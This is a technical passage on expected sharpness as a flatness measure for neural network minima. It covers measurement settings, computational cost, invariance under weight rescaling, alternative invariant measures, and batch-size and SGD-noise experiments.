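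The definition limits the training error to 0.1, but the search applies this limit to the drop from the network's original accuracy. The two limits are nearly the same for networks that start above 99% accuracy. The published pseudocode also ends the search when the drop is below a small threshold. Taken literally, this would end the search at the first σ that barely reduced accuracy, so the intended test is presumably whether the drop is close to 0.1.

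For small noise and a smooth loss, the inverse version carries the same information as the original. If T is the permitted rise in loss, setting (σ²/2) tr(H) equal to T gives

1/σ² = tr(H) / (2T)

which ranks networks by their Hessian trace. But a tolerance of ten percentage points of accuracy usually calls for noise well beyond the region where this formula holds. The choice of tolerance then plays the part that σ plays in the original version. In the previous section's one-weight example, the narrow slot scores about 2,700 at a tolerance of 0.01 in the loss, and the minimum with a loss of 2x² scores 200. With a tolerance of 0.1, the slot scores zero, because its loss never rises above 0.02, and the other minimum scores 20.

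Jiang and colleagues also computed a magnitude-scaled form. The noise variance for weight w_i is σ′²w_i² + ε², with ε = 0.001 so that weights equal to zero also receive noise. They searched for the largest σ′.

### Settings that change the number

Expected sharpness can be computed with either cross-entropy loss or error rate. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, noise cuts the correct class's logit lead from 10 to 1. The cross-entropy loss on that example rises from about 0.00005 to 0.31, but the error rate stays the same because the answer is still right. If the lead falls to −1, the loss is 1.31 and the example counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few noise draws with very large losses can dominate its average, while the error rate cannot exceed 1. The error rate also changes in steps, so it has no useful second derivatives and the Hessian formula does not apply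 to it.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, a hundred times the level in the 2017 experiments. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's lead over the other is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.01 at a loss of 0.01 and about 0.0001 at a loss of 0.0001. A network trained to the lower loss will therefore have an expected sharpness about 100 times lower, if small noise moves the leads of both networks equally. A loss threshold keeps such differences out of a comparison. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested sharpness and other measures as tools for choosing a model. Its main test included only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 0.01, and it repeated the test with limits of 0.005 and 0.02 and with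 no limit.

Expected sharpness is defined on the examples the network was trained on. Nakai and colleagues trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set and held back 20% for validation, so measuring sharpness on all 50,000 images would include 10,000 that the network had never fitted. Leaving out mislabelled training images can also change the result. The small classifier of Zhu and colleagues learned 1,000 correctly labelled images and 200 with random labels, and its sharpness on the 1,000 alone may differ from its sharpness on all 1,200.

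Many networks train on augmented data, such as randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images. A researcher can measure the loss on the original images or on such copies, and the results will generally differ. If copies are used, the noisy and noise-free evaluations need the same ones. Jiang and colleagues trained without augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach their loss threshold, so they did not face this choice.

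Dropout sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step. If it is left on during the measurement, it changes the loss even when no weight has moved. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, networks differed in their dropout rate (0, 0.25 or 0.5), so leaving dropout on would have made the measurement partly reflect that setting.

**Batch normalisation.** A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean m of each unit's input, divides by the standard deviation s, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training it computes m and s from the current batch, and afterwards it uses stored running averages. If the measurement recomputes m and s after adding noise to the weights, the layer undoes part of the change caused by the noise, for instance when the noise has doubled all the inputs to a unit. If the measurement uses the stored values, the layer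 does not make this correction.

Jiang and colleagues removed the batch normalisation layers before measuring sharpness, by merging each one into the weights W in front of it. Since γ(Wx − m)/s + β equals (γ/s)Wx + (β − γm/s), the new weights are γW/s and the network's output does not change, but the measured sharpness can. For example, if γ/s = 10, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.3, so noise of 0.01 falls from a third of the weight to a thirtieth. The networks in most of Neyshabur and colleagues' 2017 experiments had both batch normalisation and dropout. They describe merging the layers only for calculating weight norms, and do not mention the setting of either batch normalisation or dropout when describing the sharpness calculation. Zhu and colleagues chose VGG-11 for their larger experiments partly because it performs well without batch normalisation.

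### Cost

Each evaluation of the loss with noise takes one forward pass, the computation that turns inputs into outputs. If every noise draw uses a new batch, computing the loss without noise takes a second forward pass per draw. Worst-case sharpness requires more computation because it needs gradients. Neyshabur and colleagues measured it with 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, each with a forward and a backward pass.

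The main alternative is to estimate the trace of the Hessian H directly, which does not require the full matrix. Writing out H is possible only for very small networks, since it has about 128 million entries for 11,330 weights and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion weights. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀHv is tr(H), and software can compute Hv by differentiating the gradient once more. As a rule of thumb, computing Hv takes as much computation as two gradients, or about six forward passes.

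With Gaussian v, one such estimate has relative error √(2 tr(H²))/tr(H), the same as one noise draw near a minimum. Both methods therefore need the same number of draws for a given precision, but the trace takes roughly three to six times as much computation. The trace estimate requires no choice of σ, and the slope adds no sampling error. However, it misses the effect of ReLU kinks, which do not appear in the second derivatives.

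For a language model, memory matters as much as arithmetic. The backward passes used to compute Hv must store intermediate results from every layer, while a noisy forward pass needs only the weights and some way to restore them after the noise is added. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 7 billion weights and a batch of 64 texts of 1,000 tokens, this is about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations. At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a processor would need about 75 minutes for 1,000 noise draws on one fixed batch.

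In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models, the representable values near 0.03 are about 0.00012 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.00003 would leave most weights of that size unchanged after rounding. Adding the noise in 32-bit precision is safer. At that precision, 7 billion weights take up 28 gigabytes.

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial run of 100 steps to predict how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset). One of its 24 predictors is a cruder version of this measure, a flatness score computed by perturbing the weights and recording the change in loss. The main experiments covered more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

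### What a paper needs to report

Two published values are comparable only if both papers give:

- the noise formula and its scale, and whether the noise also went into biases and normalisation parameters;
- the number of weights, since the length of the noise vector is σ√n;
- the loss function, and its value without noise;
- the examples used, how many went into each draw, and any augmentation;
- the treatment of dropout and batch normalisation;
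- the number of draws and the standard error.

The inverse version takes a tolerance and a search range in place of the noise scale. The ranking of networks can depend on the noise scale or tolerance, so results at several values are worth the extra computation.

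## How rescaling the weights changes the measure

Two networks that give the same output for every input can have very different expected sharpness. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 against most definitions of flatness then in use, and it also applies to expected sharpness under Gaussian noise. Scaling the noise to the size of each weight largely answers the objection. But a network can also lower its expected sharpness by becoming more confident in the same decisions, and scaling the noise does not fix that.

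### One function, many sharpness values

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. In a network with one hidden layer, W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is the ReLU, multiplying W₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α therefore leaves the output unchanged for every x. The training loss, test error and generalisation gap also stay the same.

The curvature changes. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling divides the second derivatives for the weights in W₁ by α² and multiplies those for W₂ by α². If T₁ and T₂ are the two layers' shares of the Hessian trace, the new trace is

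T₁/α² + α²T₂

which can be as large as one likes. So if one minimum does better on new data than another, a rescaled copy of the better one is also the sharper of the two.

For noise of any size, an exact relation holds. Adding noise ν₁ and ν₂ to the rescaled network gives

(W₂/α + ν₂) φ((αW₁ + ν₁)x) = (W₂ + αν₂) φ((W₁ + ν₁/α)x)

The right-hand side is the original network with noise of standard deviation σ/α in layer 1 and ασ in layer 2. With α = 10 and σ = 0.01, the rescaled network has the same expected sharpness as the original with noise of 0.001 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2.

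The smallest case is the two-weight example from earlier, with the loss halved to ½(ab − 1)². One hidden unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, both positive. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. With uniform noise ν_a and ν_b, the error at such a pair becomes aν_b + bν_a + ν_aν_b, and averaging half its square gives an expected sharpness of exactly

(σ²/2)(a² + b²) + σ⁴/2

At σ = 0.01, the pair a = b = 1 has an expected sharpness of 0.0001, and the pair a = 10, b = 0.1 has 0.005. The second pair is 50 times as sharp, although both compute the same function. These values leave out the ReLU, which stays active as long as a is much larger than the noise.

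Neyshabur and colleagues hoped that sharpness together with the norm of the weights would control generalisation. Adding the norm does not help here, because the squared norm, a² + b², rises from 2 to about 100 between the two pairs, and the sharpness also grows by a factor of about 50. The norm enters the PAC-Bayes bound through the KL term. Even with the best σ for each pair, the bound is larger for the lopsided pair, because the sharpness and KL terms are both larger for that pair at every σ.

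Individual hidden units can be rescaled as well as whole layers. In *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019) give each hidden unit its own factor, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones. A network with 10,000 hidden units can thus be rescaled in 10,000 independent ways without changing its function. They state as a theorem that expected sharpness is not invariant under these changes. Their proof for the average case is loose, but the result for whole layers follows from the relation above, and the same calculation works for a single unit.

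Rescaling can also increase expected sharpness, even though this measure adds up curvature over many directions while the largest eigenvalue concerns only one. In a network with several layers, Dinh and colleagues shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarge that one to compensate. This can push nearly all of the non-zero eigenvalues above any chosen number. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer. If 100,000 eigenvalues are non-zero and the smallest layer has 10,000 weights, at least 90,000 of them can be made arbitrarily large.

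Measuring flatness by the volume of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's low-loss region has the opposite problem. That volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima would be equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region where ab lies within ε of 1 is a strip along the curve ab = 1, with a width of 2ε/a in the b direction. Each tenfold increase in a adds the same area, about 4.6ε, and the strip never ends, so its total area is infinite.

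### Noise in proportion to each weight

Suppose the noise on each weight has standard deviation ρ|w_i| instead of σ. In the example, the noisy weights are a(1 + ρz_a) and b(1 + ρz_b), where z_a and z_b are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Since ab = 1, the error is ρz_a + ρz_b + ρ²z_az_b, and the expected sharpness is

½(2ρ² + ρ⁴)

Neither a nor b appears in it. At ρ = 0.01 it is 0.0001 for both pairs.

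The general argument is short. Multiply each weight w_i by a positive number c_i, chosen so that the network's function stays the same whatever the weights are. The noise on the new weight c_iw_i has standard deviation ρc_i|w_i|, so it is c_i times a noise draw δ_i for the old weight. The noisy new weight is then

c_iw_i + c_iδ_i = c_i(w_i + δ_i)

This is a rescaled copy of the noisy old network and has the same loss, so the average over all draws is also the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* sets out this argument and credits the measure to Kwon and colleagues (2021), who called it adaptive sharpness. Preserving the function only at the trained weights would not be enough, because the noise moves the weights.

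For small noise, the formula becomes (ρ²/2) Σ_i w_i² H_ii. Rescaling multiplies w_i² by c_i² and divides H_ii by c_i², so each term stays the same.

The same argument covers normalisation layers. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, because the normalisation divides the factor out. But uniform noise of a given σ is now a tenth as large relative to those weights, and the layer's share of the Hessian trace falls by a factor of 100. A network can therefore look flatter just because its weights have grown. Noise proportional to the weights grows with them, so the measure stays the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* checks that this invariance also holds for the scale changes in vision transformers, for instance between the two weight matrices that produce the attention scores.

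Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) used noise with standard deviation α(10|w_i| + 1), which lies between uniform and magnitude-scaled noise. The +1 adds the same amount, α, to the standard deviation for every weight, and this part does not shrink when rescaling shrinks the weight. The table shows the expected sharpness of three pairs with ab = 1 under each noise rule.

| Noise on weight w | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | a = 100, b = 0.01 |
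|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 2017 rule, 0.001 × (10\|w\| + 1) | 0.00012 | 0.00025 | 0.0061 |
| Magnitude-scaled, 0.01 × \|w\| | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Under the 2017 rule, the first tenfold rescaling doubles the sharpness, but the next raises it by a factor of 24, because b is now so small that the fixed part of its noise is larger than the part that scales with b. Keskar and colleagues' limit on weight changes, α(|w_i| + 1), has the same defect, since its fixed part is the larger one for weights with magnitude below 1.

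Without the +1, noise scaled by weight magnitude would never move a weight of zero, so the measure would not capture the earlier example in which changing one weight from 0 to 0.1 raised the output elevenfold. Jiang and colleagues add a small constant ε for the same reason, and it also prevents their measure from being exactly invariant.

Under magnitude-scaled noise, the measure can also change when weights are mixed together in a way that leaves the network's output the same. Suppose an attention score is the product of a row (1, 0) and a column (1, 0), which is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the score at 1. Under uniform noise, the variance of the score is about 2σ² before and after the rotation. Under magnitude-scaled noise, it falls from about 2ρ² to ρ². Magnitude-scaled noise therefore removes the dependence on rescaling but introduces a dependence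 on rotation that uniform noise doesn't have.

Many transformers also use GELU, a smooth activation, instead of ReLU, and scaling GELU's input scales its output only approximately. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, whereas exact scaling would give 1.68. Rescaling such a layer therefore changes the function, so the two versions no longer have to be equally sharp.

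### Confident outputs

A classifier's decisions depend only on which score is highest. Multiplying the last layer by 5 multiplies every score by 5, which changes no decision but changes the predicted probabilities, the cross-entropy loss and its curvature. Unlike the rescaling discussed so far, no other layer is divided by 5 to compensate.

In a two-class logistic classifier with a single score s for the correct class, the curvature of the loss with respect to s is p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Raising the score from 2 to 10 cuts the curvature from 0.105 to 0.000045, a factor of about 2,300, without changing the decision. Scaling the noise to the magnitude of the weights reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If s is a weight times an input, the measure becomes (ρ²/2)s²p(1 − p), and s²p(1 − p) falls from 0.42 to 0.0045, so the more confident classifier is still about 90 times flatter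 by this measure.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used this to predict that L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, should lead to minima that are sharper but generalise better. In a deep network with a cross-entropy loss close to zero, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights times an exponential that shrinks as the scores grow. The exponential dominates, so large weights and a low loss go with low curvature. The penalty keeps the weights small, which should raise the curvature, and it usually improves accuracy on new data. Granziol trained networks with and without the penalty, and the results matched the prediction.

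| Network and data | Curvature without penalty | Curvature with penalty | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.0132 (mean eigenvalue) | 0.0171 | 93.48% → 94.08% |
| One hidden layer of 100 units, MNIST | 0.12 (Frobenius norm) | 0.16 | 94.4% → 96.7% |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.00005 (Frobenius norm) | 0.003 | 73.12% → 77.36% |

The Frobenius norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Granziol switched to it when some eigenvalues were negative and could have cancelled positive ones.

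Only the logistic regression result can be converted directly into expected sharpness. That model has 7,850 weights, so the Hessian trace is about 104 without the penalty and 134 with it. At σ = 0.01, the small-noise formula gives an expected sharpness of 0.0052 without the penalty and 0.0067 with it. The difference is modest, but rescaling does not confound it, because the model has no hidden layers or normalisation.

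PreResNet-164 uses batch normalisation, so its 60-fold difference may have two causes. The penalty shrinks the weights before normalisation layers, which makes any fixed change to them relatively larger, and it also limits the confidence of the outputs. Magnitude-scaled noise would correct for the shrunken weights but not for the limited confidence.

Granziol also compared SGD with Gadam on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. Gadam combines the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, with averaging of the weights over training. It reached better validation accuracy than SGD with similar training accuracy (99.81% against 99.64%), but the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was nearly 40 times that of the SGD solution, or 35 times with batch normalisation in prediction mode. The figure in the abstract is 30 times. The two methods also used different settings for the weight penalty, so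 this comparison too does not separate the shape of the minimum from the size of the weights.

**Logit normalisation.** The usual repair for confident outputs is to divide the scores, or logits, by their spread before computing the loss. With K classes, scores f₁ to f_K and mean score m, the normalised score for class i is

f_i / √[(1/K) Σ_k (f_k − m)²]

Multiplying all scores by 5 also multiplies the denominator by 5, so the normalised scores stay the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced this normalisation in *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019), reasoning that a sharpness measure should not change when the model's accuracy does not. They call their choice of formula heuristic.

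Normalising the outputs prevents the loss from approaching zero. With ten classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class has a high score and the other nine have equal low ones. The gap between them after normalisation is always 3.33, so the loss cannot fall below 0.28. The trained network also need not be at a minimum of the normalised loss. The method fails with two classes because the gap between the two normalised scores is always 2, so small noise has no effect on the loss until it flips a decision.

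Sharpness under this loss also depends on things other than scale, such as how evenly the scores of the wrong classes are spread. This spread is a property of the network's predictions and does not depend on how its weights are parameterized, so a sharpness measure may reasonably reflect it.

### Other measures that survive rescaling

**Normalised sharpness.** Tsuzuku and colleagues started from a PAC-Bayes bound and let each layer have its own noise variance σ². For a layer with weight matrix W and share T of the Hessian trace, more noise raises the sharpness term, Tσ² (they omit the factor of ½), and lowers the KL term, ‖W‖²/(2λσ²), where λ is a constant from the bound. At the variance that minimises their sum, the sum is proportional to √(‖W‖²T). Adding √(‖W‖²T) over the layers gives a measure that rescaling doesn't change. In the two-weight example the terms are √(a²b²) and √(b²a²), so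 the measure is 2 for every pair.

Whole-layer balancing does not cover the rescaling of single units. Tsuzuku and colleagues illustrate this with two small matrices:

- W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- W₂ has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

Dividing the first row of W₁ by 10 and multiplying the first column of W₂ by 10 does not change the network's function, but it raises the norm of W₂ from 13.2 to 86.6. The full measure therefore gives each row and each column its own scale, and the noise for each weight is the product of its row and column scales. Gradient descent reliably finds the best scales because the problem is convex (free of false minima) when written in terms of the logarithms of the scales.

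One could also give each weight its own scale, as magnitude-scaled noise does. Tsuzuku and colleagues reject this because the bound then contains a constant that grows with the number of weights. Ten layers of 1,000 units would need about 20,000 scales for rows and columns, but about 10 million for single weights. This objection applies to the bound, and magnitude-scaled noise can still be used to compare networks.

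Normalised sharpness takes more computation than a noise average because it needs an estimate of the second derivative for every weight, with negative estimates set to zero. It also doesn't measure a rise in loss, so a value of 50 has no direct meaning on its own.

**Relative flatness.** Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, look at one layer only. They treat everything before it as a fixed way of turning an input into a list of m features, φ(x), which the layer multiplies by its weight matrix w. Changing the features from φ(x) to φ(x) + Aφ(x), for some matrix A, has the same effect on the output as changing the weights from w to w + wA. Robustness to small changes in the features is therefore the same thing as flatness in certain weight directions, with changes that grow with the weights. Averaging the rise in loss over random rotations A of size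 δ gives, for small δ, (δ²/2m) times

κ = Σ_{s,s′} ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ tr(H_{s,s′})

Here w_s is the row of weights that feeds output s of the layer, ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the dot product of two rows, and H_{s,s′} contains the second derivatives for that pair of rows. In the two-weight example, with b as the chosen layer, κ = b² × a² = 1 for every pair (a, b).

Multiplying one whole layer and dividing another by the same factor leaves κ unchanged. Rescaling a single unit also leaves it unchanged, unless that unit produces one of the features, in which case κ is unchanged only if one first standardises the features by their variance. A larger limitation is that κ ignores noise in every other layer. Linking κ to performance on new data also requires assuming that small changes in the features do not change the correct label. When Petzka and colleagues removed that property from synthetic data, relative flatness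 no longer correlated with the generalisation gap.

A version for convolutional networks avoids estimating second derivatives. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, treat networks whose last step averages each feature over the image and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. For one image with averaged features φ̄ and class probabilities p_j, the trace of the Hessian for that classifier is exactly

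‖φ̄‖² Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

On random inputs in batches of 30, with 50 filters, this took 0.005 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for exact differentiation and 3.7 seconds for a random estimate with 500 samples.

The published flatness measure multiplies each class's term by the squared length of its filter (its row of weights). It leaves out the products between different classes that appear in κ, so it can change when the same number is added to every filter, even though the probabilities don't. Suppose two classes have filters of 1 and −1 on a single feature. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9 and doesn't change any probability. The full κ stays the same, but the simplified measure grows from 2p(1 − p) to 202p(1 − p). The simplified measure also keeps the factor p(1 − p), so a more confident classifier still counts as flatter.

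Yi and colleagues add noise to the values of paths. A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on each path through it and divides the next weight by the same number, so path values do not change. The two-weight network has a single path, with value ab = 1, and adding noise to that value gives an expected sharpness of σ²/2 for every pair (a, b) with that product.

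In larger networks, paths share weights, so their values are not all independent. A hidden unit with two inputs and two outputs has four paths through it, but any three of their values determine the fourth. Yi and colleagues therefore keep only an independent set of paths, whose size is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Their construction holds some weights fixed. Adding noise of the same size to every path value also raises the original question again, since some path values are far larger than others.

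*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures curvature relative to how strongly each weight affects the predicted probabilities. The Fisher matrix G describes that influence, and its entries are averages of products of the slopes of the log-probability. The measure is tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. At a true minimum, any smooth change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the measure stays the same. In theory, this covers far more than rescaling, including the rotations that change sharpness measured with magnitude-scaled noise.

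In practice the claim is weaker. The proof requires G to be invertible, but in a ReLU network it is not, because moving the weights along a rescaling changes no probability. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that the continuum of equivalent weights makes this kind of matrix singular. For logistic regression without redundant weights, G equals H when both are computed on the same inputs, so tr(G⁻¹H) equals the number of weights at every solution and cannot be used to compare solutions.

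In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues instead compute the sum of H_ii/(G_ii + λ), where λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is not exactly invariant and attribute this to keeping only the diagonal of G. For rescaling, however, the diagonal would be enough, since H_ii and G_ii both shrink by c_i², but adding λ to G_ii prevents these factors from canceling. In their MNIST results, the Fisher-based value is close to 500 times the plain Hessian trace at every batch size (for example, 71,656 against 143.7 at a batch size of 512). They explain this by saying that the entries of the Fisher matrix are nearly equal, but a λ much larger than those entries would also produce this pattern. The Fisher-based measure ranked these networks in the same order as the Hessian trace.

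### Do trained networks take such scalings?

Granziol replies to Dinh and colleagues that nobody rescales a network after training it. Rescaling can also make the gradient arbitrarily large or change its direction, yet gradient descent finds good solutions. Parameterisation is fixed in practice, so an argument based on hypothetical rescaled networks may have little relevance to real ones.

The two-weight example supports part of this reply. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η, and on the curve ab = 1 that eigenvalue is a² + b². At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which rules out the pair (10, 0.1), with an eigenvalue of about 100, and all more extreme copies. But pairs with a² + b² from 2 to nearly 20 remain possible, so expected sharpness can still differ almost tenfold between runs that learn the same function.

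A run's endpoint within that range depends on its starting point. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² change by equal amounts. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (4, 0) ends near (4, 0.25), which is eight times as sharp. An L2 penalty gradually shrinks a² − b² to zero, bringing a and b towards equal magnitude. Networks that share an initialization scheme and a penalty may therefore be comparable without correcting the measure, but those that differ in either may not be.

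Normalisation layers weaken the reply further. When the scale of a layer's weights has no effect on the loss, the gradient is always at right angles to those weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem every plain gradient step makes the weight vector longer. Without a penalty on weight size, a run that takes larger steps can end with larger weights and, for that reason alone, a lower measured sharpness. Researchers vary both the learning rate and this penalty when they ask whether flatter minima generalise better.

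Tsuzuku and colleagues tested the measures on networks whose weights had not been rescaled. They trained 100 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, choosing a new proportion of random labels, from 0 to 100%, for each one. The networks had no regularisation and reached nearly perfect training accuracy. The generalisation gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the plain Hessian trace and 0.91 with normalised sharpness. In the larger models with normalisation layers, the plain measures no longer distinguished the networks trained on random labels.

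This is good evidence that scale matters in ordinary training, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Normalised sharpness used normalised logits and the trace used ordinary cross-entropy, so the two measures differed in how they treated both the weights and the outputs. The gaps also came mostly from the random labels, an easier contrast than one between networks all trained on the same correct labels.

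## What the measure shows about where a training run ended

When researchers say that a training run found a flat minimum, they are comparing two endpoints. They train the same network on the same data in two ways, measure expected sharpness at both endpoints with the same σ, and call the endpoint with the lower value flatter. No value counts as flat in itself. Zhu and colleagues used a σ of 0.01 for both of their networks, but the noise vector has a length of about 1.1 in the smaller network and 31 in the larger, so we can't infer a typical sharpness for one from the other.

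Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise cancels the effect of its slope at the endpoint, so a low expected sharpness does not show that the run ended at a minimum. Only the gradient norm shows whether the run has stopped descending.

### A small batch against a large one

Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, made one such comparison at several noise scales. Johannsen trained two copies of a convolutional network with about 814,000 weights on CIFAR-10, one with a batch size of 32 and the other with a batch size of 1,024. The small-batch network reached 85.78% test accuracy and the large-batch network 84.17%. Johannsen then added Gaussian noise to the weights and averaged the training loss over five draws of the noise. The table gives this average as a multiple of the network's loss without noise.

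| Noise scale σ | Batches of 32 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 0.002 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| 0.005 | 2.58 | 20.3 |
| 0.01 | 54.5 | 463 |

The large-batch endpoint is sharper at every σ, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Each multiple is relative to that network's own loss without noise, whereas expected sharpness is the difference between the loss with noise and the loss without it. If the small-batch network had a loss of 0.002 and the large-batch network 0.0002, their expected sharpness at σ = 0.005 would be nearly equal, at 0.0032 and 0.0039. With the two losses swapped, it would be 0.0003 and 0.039. With five draws, the sampling error can also be as high as 63% near a minimum.

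The small-batch network's lower sharpness could also come from more confident outputs. Batches of 32 give 32 times as many steps as batches of 1,024 over the same number of passes through the data. If the extra steps made the network's outputs more confident, its cross-entropy loss would curve less even if both networks predicted the same classes.

### The large-batch finding

Interest in such comparisons goes back to Keskar and colleagues, who in 2016 trained six networks with the Adam optimiser. They trained each network from five random starting points with batches of 256, and again with batches of 10% of the training data. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but the large-batch networks did worse on new data and had much higher worst-case sharpness. The table gives this sharpness for weight changes limited by α = 0.0005.

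| Network and data | Test accuracy, small → large batch | Worst-case sharpness, small → large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% → 97.81% | 0.61 → 42.9 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% → 59.45% | 0.90 → 93.2 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% → 77.26% | 7.08 → 227 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% → 87.26% | 2.07 → 175 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% → 46.45% | 8.56 → 105 |
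| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% → 57.81% | 4.07 → 109 |

These values describe the worst weight change rather than the average one. The difference matters because the loss around the large-batch endpoints rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. But when Keskar and colleagues limited the search to 100 random directions, the large-batch endpoints were still sharper than the small-batch ones on all six networks.

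"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" proposes that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes a run out of sharp basins, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this. The paper tests the idea by saving a small-batch run after each of its 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and continuing from each saved point with large batches. The continuations from the first few epochs ended in sharp basins and did no better on test data than runs that used large batches throughout. This fits the proposal, but changing the batch size changes the direction of the noise and the number of steps as well as the amount of noise.

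### Changing only the noise

Zhu and colleagues separated these factors by starting every run from the same sharp endpoint. Their network had 11,330 weights, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 50 units. They trained it on 1,200 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and 200 of the images had random labels. Gradient descent on the full training set ran for 3,000 steps and reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss.

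From that point they continued training in eight ways, all with a learning rate of 0.07. One run used ordinary SGD with batches of 20, and another used full-batch gradient descent without noise. The other six added Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient and differed in how they spread it over the weights. In most of these runs, they matched the total variance of the noise to that of SGD's own noise. The test accuracies come from their conference slides.

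| Noise after step 3,000 | Final test accuracy | Left the sharp endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| None (full-batch descent) | 66.22% | No |
| Uniform, size tuned for best results | 66.33% | No |
| Uniform, same total variance as SGD's | 66.17% | No |
| SGD's variance for each weight, but independent between weights | 66.41% | No |
| SGD | 68.79% | Yes |
| Along the 20 main directions of SGD's noise | 68.83% | Yes |
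| Along the 20 steepest directions of the Hessian | 68.74% | Yes |
| Along the single steepest direction | 68.90% | Yes |

The expected-sharpness curves divide the methods in the same way. The four runs whose noise pointed along steep directions moved to flatter regions, and the others stayed where full-batch descent had left them. The split appears within the first 50 steps. The smallest accuracy gap between the two groups is 2.33 points, about ten times the spread within either group, although the accuracies are reported without ranges over repeated runs.

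The fourth row is the most informative. Its noise matched SGD's in size for every weight but lacked the correlations between weights, and it did not move the network. The amount of noise alone therefore does not explain why SGD left the sharp endpoint.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG-11, which has 9,750,922 weights, on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Full-batch descent ran for 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on SVHN before the runs split. SGD, with batches of 100, again moved away from the sharp endpoint and did better on test data than full-batch descent and runs with three kinds of artificial noise. Finding the steepest Hessian directions would have taken too much computation for a network this size, so these experiments confirm that uniform noise fails but do not test whether noise along those directions alone is enough.

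A later fall in the curves is harder to interpret. Late in the SGD run on FashionMNIST, the product of noise and curvature that Zhu and colleagues used to measure SGD's tendency to escape a minimum was about 10⁷ times smaller than at the start. They concluded that SGD had reached a minimum it could hardly escape, but the network's growing confidence could also explain the drop. With cross-entropy loss, when the network gives the wrong classes a small total probability q, the curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to q and the variance of the gradient noise in proportion to q², so their product shrinks as q³. A fall in q from 0.01 to 0.00005 would account for the whole drop. It would also lower expected sharpness by a factor of about 200 for small noise. Growing confidence cannot explain the early split, in which test accuracy rose by more than two points, because confidence alone doesn't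 change which class the network predicts.

### Why noise along steep directions matters

The mechanism that Zhu and colleagues propose rests on the average rise in loss under the noise that SGD itself produces, in place of uniform noise. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the gradient noise in one batch. One step moves the weights by η times the noise, so near a minimum it raises the average loss by

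(η²/2) tr(HΣ)

where tr(HΣ) adds up the noise variance in each Hessian direction multiplied by the curvature there. If Σ is uniform, this is the familiar formula with the Hessian trace. If the noise lies mostly along steep directions, the rise is much larger for the same total variance.

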